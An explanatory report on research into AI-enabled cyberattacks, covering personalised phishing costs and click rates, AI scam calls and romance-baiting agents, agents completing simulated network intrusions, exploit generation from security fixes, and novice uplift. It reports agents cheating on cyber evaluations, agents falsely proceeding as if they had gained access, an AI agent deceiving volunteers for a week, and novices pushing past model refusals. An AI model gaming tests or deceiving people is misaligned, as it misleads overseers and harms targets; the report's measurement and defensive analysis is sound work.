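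The AI's emails worked least well on the people it had the most information about. The researchers divided the recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles. Click rates for the personalised emails were 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium profiles and 6.3% for those with long ones. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails at a rate of about 5.5%, so personalisation made almost no difference for them. The team found that the models kept fewer concrete details when they had more information to work with. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited invitations.

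### Three cents an email

Producing 4,010 personalised emails took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, or 45 seconds each. An attacker with ten processors could finish in about five hours. Czybik and colleagues put the total cost at about $120, or $0.03 per email. The human took seven minutes per email and would have needed 468 hours, nearly twelve working weeks, to write the same number.

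At these rates, each click costs the AI attacker about $0.30. If a person matched the expert's 24.2%, each click would cost about $1.08 at the global average wage and more than $16 at the average American wage. The saving is largest where labour is expensive, so a criminal group with skilled but very badly paid writers would gain less per click by switching to AI. Without AI, though, it could never grow as fast as a group that only has to rent more computers.

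A per-target cost of three cents rules out very few people.

### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

Heiding and colleagues wrote to volunteers who expected relevant emails from them, whereas the Braunschweig staff expected phishing and had already received training. The staff also included administrative and technical workers with no particular interest in research projects. An earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues found that people click more when they haven't been warned.

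Click rates on the unpersonalised emails give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the first experiment, 12% of people clicked on adapted spam, while at Braunschweig about 4% clicked on generic phishing. If the volunteers were three times as likely to click on any email, that would explain more than half of the difference between 54% and 10%. The estimate is crude because the unpersonalised emails also differed between the two experiments.

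The AI emails also differed in quality. Heiding and colleagues used two of the best models available in 2024, a flexible web search and instructions they had refined at length. Czybik and colleagues used small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They needed models that ran locally, both to comply with the university's privacy rules and to simulate a secretive attacker. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. They regard their 10% as a lower bound for what an attacker could achieve.

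Newer models may well write more convincing emails than the models in either experiment did. Neither experiment measures by how much, but the 24.2% rate for human-written emails suggests there was room to improve. The Braunschweig rates are the better guide to what a real campaign would achieve, because the recipients had not volunteered and the groups were large. The 54% rate is closer to what AI might achieve against people who already expect to hear from a stranger.

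### The 54% in Microsoft's report

Many people have seen the 54% figure presented as a Microsoft statistic. Microsoft's *AI’s double-edged influence* (2025), a summary sheet for the company's yearly security report, compares a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing with 12% for standard attempts but cites no study. An endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's incident-response team unless otherwise stated. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated both percentages and the claim of 50-fold profitability as findings of the Microsoft report.

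All three numbers match those of Heiding and colleagues, and Microsoft's full report (2025) cites their preprint as the source of the 50-fold figure. The 54% almost certainly comes from the same preprint, so it describes 14 clicks by 26 volunteers. Microsoft, which screens five billion emails a day, did not observe that rate in its customers' inboxes.

### Would a filter stop the emails?

The university in Braunschweig exempted the training emails from its spam filter. When the researchers ran 3,949 of their emails through the filter, it flagged one. They think it could have caught more by looking for the names of the invented senders, which many of the emails shared.

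Language models may do better at detecting phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were, 363 of them phishing and 18 legitimate. It detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment with volunteers, while GPT-4o caught only 15% of them. Oddly, Claude did worst on ordinary phishing emails from public collections, missing 19% of them.

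Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that a filter is usable. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 18. Even a much lower rate would cause trouble, because genuine mail is far more common than phishing. Suppose 100 emails in 10,000 are phishing, roughly the share the researchers cite. A filter that caught 97 of them and had a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag 99 genuine emails. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and that clue is missing when a phishing email comes from a colleague's hijacked account.

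Cost is less of an obstacle to screening. The team estimates that newer models could screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9, or less than a cent each. But the defender has to pay to screen every email, while the attacker pays only for the phishing emails, at three or four cents each.

### From a click to a loss

Neither team measured what happened after the click. In a real attack, the victim then has to type a password into a false page or open a harmful file, and the attacker has to get something of value from that. Many victims will notice the deception before that point. Others have accounts with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. According to Microsoft, this reduces the risk of account takeover by more than 99%.

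Suppose an attacker spends $30 to send AI-personalised emails to 1,000 people, and 100 of them click. With the marketing rates and the $136 from the economic model above, those clicks bring in about $320, with a range from $82 to $1,074. Even the lowest estimate covers the cost of the emails, but the sums are small, and the attacker also has to pay to collect the money. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the share of clicks that make money for the attacker, which nobody has measured.

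An attacker breaking into an organisation may need only one careless employee. If people decide independently whether to click, a 90% chance of at least one click takes 22 emails at a 10% click rate and 58 at a 3.9% rate. At a university with thousands of staff, a generic email to everyone is enough. Personalisation makes more difference when the target is a firm with twenty employees or one particular person, and when every additional email increases the risk that somebody reports the campaign.

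Phishing was the way in for 6% of the cases that Microsoft's incident-response team handled in the year to June 2025, down from 8% a year earlier. Intruders used valid accounts in a further 11%, and some of the passwords for those accounts may have come from phishing. The decline does not suggest a wave of successful intrusions by email, but it is not evidence that AI phishing fails either.

### Phone calls and long conversations

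Some experiments go beyond the first message. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, a 2024 study of automated scam calls, tested software that phoned volunteers and tried to obtain sensitive information from them. The volunteers did not know that the caller was a machine, and each new group received stronger warnings about revealing data to strangers. For ethical reasons, the data was invented. The volunteers lost nothing by revealing it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how carefully people protect their own bank details.

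The voice in an AI scam call also has to sound human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), researchers played people recordings of scam calls by AI and human speakers, and the listeners could not reliably tell them apart. They mistook some AI voices for human ones, and took some human speakers for machines because those speakers sounded monotonous. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would have done what the caller asked.

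*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance in a study of romance-baiting, a scam in which a fraudster befriends someone online over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted by text with two new acquaintances for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

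The difference in compliance amounts to six people, and the plausible ranges for the two rates, 27–65% and 7–39%, overlap. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers expect them to be less persuasive than experienced fraudsters. The volunteers had agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop answering at any time. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, though for reasons unrelated to the conversations.

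The AI agent kept up a friendship for a week without being found out. A few volunteers suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations the team tested, because friendly conversation contains nothing that such filters are designed to detect.

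Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside these scam operations to find out how much of the fraudsters' work a model could take over. Most were survivors of trafficking who had been forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, mostly by text and from prepared scripts.

Senior staff take over to extract the money. Insiders described this stage as too critical to automate, and the researchers expect people to keep doing it. If software replaced everyone else in the Myanmar division, about 39 people would remain to run the operation, launder the proceeds and deal with every victim the software had prepared.

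## Can AI agents carry out an intrusion from start to finish?

Stealing a password or getting someone to click a malicious link gives an attacker only initial access to a network. The attacker then has to find out what is on the network, gain wider access and reach whatever is worth stealing, which can take dozens of steps that build on one another. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), no AI model had completed such a sequence before April 2026. At least three have done so since, but only on simulated networks and only in some attempts.

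### Why long sequences fail

Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps, an agent gets one try at each, and every try has the same chance p of working, whatever happened before. The chance that the agent completes the whole intrusion is then

P = p³².

If each step of a 32-step intrusion succeeds 95% of the time, the whole intrusion succeeds about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. An agent needs to be almost 98% reliable at each step to finish half of its attempts.

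Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step cyber range in three of ten attempts, far more often than its results on separate puzzles would suggest. It succeeded 73% of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. With a 73% chance at each of the 32 steps, it would finish the range about once in 24,000 attempts. Most steps in the range are probably easier than an expert puzzle, and the calculation leaves out the agent's ability to recover from mistakes.

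A person who mistypes a command reads the error message and tries again, and an agent can do the same. If it may try each step up to k times, its chance of getting through one step is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of completing the intrusion is

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]³².

| Chance that one try works | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
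| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that fails one in five attempts at a step would almost never complete an intrusion if it had to get every step right the first time. With up to three attempts at each step, it would succeed about three times in four.

Retries help this much only if the agent notices that a step has failed, the failure does no lasting harm, and the next try has a fresh chance of working. Retrying doesn't help an agent that doesn't know how to do the step. On a defended network, a failed try might also set off an alarm.

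### The 32-step range

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take an estimated 20 hours of human work to complete. It has about 20 machines, and its steps are checkpoints along a largely sequential path, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers give the agent initial access to the network, so completing the range does not show that it could have broken in by itself.

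In results the AI Security Institute published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the intrusion, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven that failed. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In the one-try model above, an average of 22 steps corresponds to a completion rate of about 46%. The observed rate of 30% is lower, which could be because a few steps are much harder than the rest, but ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. It is also hard to tell why an agent stalls. It may lack the technical skill for a particular step or lose track of a long plan.

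The institute then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 83% for a result of 6 of 10, and from 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. Chance alone could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

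The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Progress on both ranges makes it less likely that luck explains the whole improvement.

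Improving an agent's success rate at each step by about two percentage points can double the share of attacks it completes. In the one-try model, raising that rate from 96.3% to 98.4% raises the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

Agents sometimes reach a goal in ways the testers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless testers remove such cases, a count of successes may overstate an agent's skill at the intended task.

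### Later models

By July 2026, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, according to a joint evaluation (2026) by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Three months earlier, the first version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22. The open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed all 32 in one attempt in ten. The range is becoming less useful for telling the leading models apart as they approach its end, and AISI is building harder ones.

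OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on a different set of tests, ten long scenarios that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failed steps. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, so its average success rate in those nine was about two thirds.

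In Irregular's separate, shorter tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52%, barely above the earlier model's 51%. The company also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protection.

OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating none of its earlier models had received. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists two conditions, either of which qualifies a model. Under the first, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Under the second, it can devise and carry out complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

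OpenAI's evidence, which includes working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, concerns the first condition. The rating therefore doesn't establish that Astra can carry out a whole intrusion against a well-protected organisation. OpenAI reports success against hardened targets while Irregular does not, so they may mean different things by "hardened".

### How researchers measure the time horizon

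AISI has published results for only two ranges, too few to chart a trend. It tracks progress with a larger suite of self-contained tasks that each test a narrower skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. From these it calculates a cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes.

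The calculation starts with a human completion time for every task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. In its simplest form, such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P(t) equals 0.8.

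If a model has an h of 60 minutes and a b of 1, its chance of success is 80% when t is a quarter of h, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The length of a model's horizon therefore depends on the success rate the researcher chooses. AISI mostly uses 80%. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

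The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable model at each date. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

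The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The institute could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

### Reasons for caution about the trend

The test was almost too easy for the two models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, researchers can't find the task length at which its reliability drops, so the upper limits on both horizons are very uncertain.

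The six longest tasks also have few human timings, and other experts might have been faster or slower. Other long tasks could have been easier or harder for AI, because AI and people don't always find the same tasks difficult. The trend also depends on a small number of models, but when AISI left out any one of the models before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

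Data from outside the institute offer some support. METR, a non-profit research group, measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, and AISI calculated from METR's data that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. However, software engineering overlaps with hacking, and both sets of tests used similar models, so the two results are not fully independent. Their agreement makes rapid progress on well-defined computer tasks more credible, but neither set of tasks involves a real target. AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect summary of past results and does not treat it as a forecast.

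### What larger token budgets add

The budget of 2.5 million tokens keeps the horizons comparable between models, but it is low. The range tests allow 40 times as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 2.5 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete the range.

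The institute found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a human longer, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and that of one slightly less capable model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. It is longer than any task in the suite in May, so it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. Two months earlier, success rates without the lower limit were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

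The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. For models from the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the lower budget. That increase would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Newer models gain more from additional tokens, so a low limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

An agent can use additional tokens for one longer attempt or several separate ones. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five separate attempts, but each one starts again from the first step. A longer attempt lets the agent keep the access it has gained, explore alternatives and correct its mistakes. In the retry calculation, a larger token budget raises k, the number of tries at each step.

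Older models made poor use of a larger budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in its earlier work with Irregular that many got stuck early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and struggled to plan far ahead. In that work, AISI gave both old and new models a tool that condensed the record of their progress, and the new models still gained more from the extra budget.

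Additional computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. For example, when an agent tries to open a protected file, it is soon clear whether the attempt worked. By contrast, on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Progress is also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

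An attacker can use more tokens than a tester allows, but has to pay for them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a range attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that completed 30% of its attempts would cost about $283 per completed attack, or $14 for each hour the attack would take an expert. That is cheap for an attack on a company, but a single attempt costs nearly 3,000 times as much as one of the personalised emails in the Braunschweig experiment. Long intrusions would therefore be profitable only against targets from which an attacker can expect at least a few hundred dollars.

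The range results do not show how long an AI agent takes to complete an intrusion, because the 20 hours is for a human expert and AISI tracks its agents' progress by the tokens they use.

### Agents with and without an expert's plan

Autonomous agents performed less impressively in a Canadian experiment that used models from late 2025 and did record times. For *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) built an isolated office network and gave agents control of one machine. The agents had to reach a protected file elsewhere on the network. The second of the two scenarios had more intermediate stages than the first.

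The agents worked in three ways. Some followed a human expert's fixed list of tasks, each with a clear test of success. Others received background information about the network and wrote their own list. Fully autonomous agents received only the goal and a description of their starting point, and had to discover everything else. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed out of the total on its list.

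| Model | First scenario: expert's plan | Own plan | Autonomous | Second scenario: expert's plan | Own plan | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |

A fifth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed early, partly because of errors at the service that hosted it.

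The fractions are not directly comparable because agents without an expert's plan chose how many tasks to list. An agent can raise its score by listing easy tasks. The table also shows the best of several runs in each case, so a typical run would have done worse.

Whether the agents reached the file is easier to interpret. In the first scenario, three models with an expert's plan reached it in 17 to 33 minutes. The most successful autonomous agent worked for 199 minutes and used almost ten times as many tokens as the same model had with a plan, without reaching the file. In the second scenario, no model completed all ten tasks, even with the expert's plan.

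An AI agent can complete an attack even if it fails one of the planned steps. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 tasks on its list. The one it failed was meant to provide access for the final stage, but the agent found another route and read the protected file. When a network has several routes to the same goal, multiplying the success rates of the steps along one route underestimates the attacker's chances.

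In other runs, agents failed to recover from errors. One autonomous agent made 15 attempts at a single stage, using about 260,000 tokens, and never succeeded. Agents often repeated nearly the same action and got the same error, so their attempts were far from independent. Some also continued as if they had gained access when they had not, which caused them to fail later. When an agent hasn't noticed its mistake, a larger budget may only let it continue in the wrong direction.

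Several differences could explain why AISI's results look better. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are newer than any model in the Canadian experiment. The longest Canadian run used 1.25 million tokens, about 4% of the smallest budget with which any model completed The Last Ones. The networks and grading also differed. Mamun and colleagues used another copy of the same model to judge each agent's work and checked those judgments by hand only for the runs with an expert's plan.

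If an expert has to study each network and write out the tasks, the expert's time limits how many networks can be attacked, even if the software then takes only 17 minutes. An agent that makes its own plan removes that limit. The range results suggest that models from 2026 can often plan for themselves on a weakly protected network, but nobody has repeated the Canadian comparison with them.

### Novices with chatbots and with agents

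Two studies by the research organisation RAND tested whether AI lets people without expertise carry out such attacks. They used the same challenges but reached very different results.

AISI commissioned the first, a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three sequences of linked security challenges. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, including some security experience.

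Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without it. On the easiest sequence, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. AI helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests that it gave them enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started.

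AI may still have made a difference. If half of the participants were novices, each group had only about 40 of them, and an 18-point gap between groups that small can easily arise by chance. Novices who finished with AI were also 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it, though that difference was not significant either. The speed comparison includes only novices who finished, and AI may have affected which ones did.

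The models' safeguards also slowed some people down. Half of those with access to AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half (one in five of everyone with access) needed three or more further messages to make progress.

In the second study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total fees. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with programs that had stopped responding. In the earlier trial, participants had failed at the harder challenges after as much as eight hours with a chatbot.

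The later study used newer models and had the AI do the work itself instead of advising a novice. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. An agent sees the result of each action directly and can try again at once. RAND's results can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of better models. To separate the two, researchers would have to test the newer models as chatbots with novices, or the older ones as agents.

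Unlike the first study, which measured what people could do, the second measured what the agent could do. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so it is an inference that novices could do the same, though a reasonable one given how little guidance the researchers provided. The low cost and short times also need a small qualification, because one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the same system.

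Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people may already be able to attack many systems whose owners have not installed available fixes. These attackers used to need ready-made programs from someone more skilled, but an agent can write a program when they need it. Installing and running the agent may still deter people with little technical experience, but the researchers expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help with installation.

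## How quickly can AI turn a published flaw into an attack?

Sperisen and colleagues' warning about unskilled attackers concerned systems whose owners had not installed available fixes. Such systems are common. Some computers install an update automatically within hours, while others get it only on a maintenance day or when someone notices it. Meanwhile the flaw is public, and attackers can learn more about it by comparing the software before and after the update.

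To use the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a program or input that triggers the flaw to the attacker's advantage. Writing one has traditionally required scarce expertise and often weeks of work. If AI can write one in hours, attacks can begin while many more machines are still unpatched.

### A patching curve

Imagine a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations run on one machine each. Half of them install the fix by day 10, half of the rest by day 20, and so on. The share still unpatched on day t is

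U(t) = 2^(−t/10).

If attacks begin on day 15, 3,536 organisations are still exposed, compared with 9,330 if they begin on day 1. The earlier start exposes 2.6 times as many, even though nobody has found a new flaw and owners patch at the same pace.

Many organisations are much slower than this. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws known to be under attack take organisations a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The last column of the table is calculated assuming that half of the organisations have installed the fix by day 87.

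| Attacks begin | Exposed if half patch by day 10 | Exposed if half patch by day 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 9,330 | 9,921 |
| Day 15 | 3,536 | 8,874 |

When organisations patch slowly, the two-week head start increases the number exposed by only 12%. Faster exploits therefore do the most damage to organisations that patch fairly promptly and could once rely on finishing in time. Slow organisations were exposed anyway, so the price of an exploit matters more to them, because cheaper exploits let attackers use flaws they would previously have ignored.

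### GPT-4 and fifteen flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave an agent the official descriptions of 15 known flaws in open-source software. Running on GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of them within five tries each. Nine other models and two conventional scanning programs exploited none. The researchers checked the results by hand.

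Each attempt cost $3.52 on average and 40% of attempts succeeded, so a successful exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25, but they assumed half an hour of work at $50 an hour and did not time anyone. Without the official description, the agent correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one, so finding the flaw was only part of its difficulty.

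The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the sample was tiny and the flaws simple. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, and the agent could search the web. Eleven of the flaws had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had probably not memorised them, but the agent could still have looked up the exploits. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues had not released their agent or its outputs, so nobody could check whether it had copied the exploits. The trade publication The Stack contacted the lead author about the paper and got no reply.

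Rohlf accepted that the agent was useful automation. But if an exploit is already public, attackers can use it without AI, so an agent that finds and runs it saves labour but does little to shorten the time to exploit. The 87% success rate also did not hold for harder targets. On CVE-Bench, a later set of 40 critical web application flaws, the best system succeeded in 13% of cases, according to *FORGE* (2026).

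### Reproducing flaws by the hundred

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a group of cooperating AI agents. The agents take an entry from CVE, the public register of software flaws, set up the affected software and try to trigger the flaw. With up to three runs per flaw, they reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%). All 841 were published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the models' training data ended.

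The average cost was $2.77 per flaw. If that average covers the failures too, each success cost about $5.44. In a smaller trial, successful runs took 18 minutes on average, and the team then set a limit of 45 minutes and $5. Experts in an earlier project spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, nearly ten hours each. The Linux flaws were different and probably harder, so the gap overstates the saving.

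The team built CVE-GENIE mainly to give defenders realistic test cases, so it needed to check success automatically. For each flaw, the system writes a separate program that runs the exploit and releases a flag only if the exploit actually triggers the flaw. Other agents review the logs for cheating, such as attacking a mock-up instead of the real software. Without these reviews, the system reproduced only eight of 15 flaws that the full version reproduced reliably. The reviews are not fully independent, because the same OpenAI model, o3, wrote the exploits and both wrote and reviewed the checking programs. The researchers also manually examined 50 successes and 50 failures from the large run.

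CVE-GENIE partly answers Rohlf's objection. Ullah and colleagues tested the system on the 15 easy flaws, chosen because it could already reproduce them reliably. Given only the short public description and the software's source code, it reproduced nine. When it had the fix but no security advisory or public exploit, it reproduced 11.

In the large run, the benefit of public exploit code is less clear because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. About half of the 841 flaws had no public exploit code, and the paper reports that these accounted for 231 of the 428 successes, which suggests that public code made no difference. But its figures for the 25 most common types of flaw give a combined success rate of 56% with public code and 43% without. Both sets of figures include many successes for which there was no published exploit to copy.

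CVE-GENIE's results varied with the type of software. It reproduced 73% of flaws in software libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. It could not operate a graphical interface, and it often used up its budget while trying to install the software. An attacker might avoid some installation problems because the target's copy is already running, but would still want a private copy to practise on.

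Later systems cost less or succeed more often, though they were tested on different flaws. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reports success rates of 83% and 54% on two sets totaling 617 flaws. In *NICE* (2026), a cheap DeepSeek model reproduced 60 of 110 flaws, as judged by an independent evaluator. The average cost was $0.73 per flaw, or about $1.34 per success if that average covers all 110.

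Reproducing a flaw is often not enough for a useful attack. Some of these demonstrations only crash a program, which can be a nuisance but gives the attacker no access to the machine.

### Working from the fix

Anthropic measured the difference between a crash and a working exploit in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave several of the company's models recent security fixes for the Firefox browser and the core of Windows. The models had source code for Firefox. For Windows, they had only the finished software, which is much harder to read, and Microsoft's short public notices. None of the models had internet access, and Anthropic had switched off its safeguards.

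The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test.

| Result | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger to cause a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time until the last crash | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Flaws it turned into working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as good at causing crashes, with 11 for Firefox and 15 for Windows, but it produced only two working exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. A model's success at causing crashes is therefore a poor guide to how many working exploits it can write.

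The checks were stricter than those in the earlier studies. A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a secret from a protected file on the unfixed version and failed on the fixed one. For Windows, the testers ran each exploit on a fresh machine, where it had to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. An AI grader also looked for cheating.

These times are best cases, because they come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assume that an attacker works on all the flaws at once. They also leave out about two hours of preparing the Windows files. But even if the work took several times as long, that would be short compared with the time fixes take to reach users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes in its public source code before it releases the updated browser, and for these flaws the median wait was 19 days. Anyone who reads the code during that time can start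 building an attack while all users are still exposed. Microsoft's automatic service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a Windows fix to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

When software makers tell customers which fixes are urgent, they also rely on exploits being hard to write. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

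Anthropic's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that one person without special expertise can now turn a month of fixes into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Fewer than half of the fixes led to exploits, the Windows exploits alone cost $15,700, and experienced researchers had prepared the test. Still, the experiment used a model from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

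Attackers may not need to wait for a public patch. Bruce Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before its patch was public, with only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a rumour could be enough for attackers to start looking for a flaw.

### What incident responders have measured

Incident responders have recorded a steep fall in the time attackers take to exploit a flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compiles the yearly figures from Mandiant, which measures this time from the release of the fix.

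| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Capable AI agents arrived too late to explain most of the fall in the mean time to exploit. The mean fell by 70 days in total, 58 of them by 2023. In tests that Fang and colleagues published in April 2024, GPT-4 was the only one of ten models that could exploit any of the flaws.

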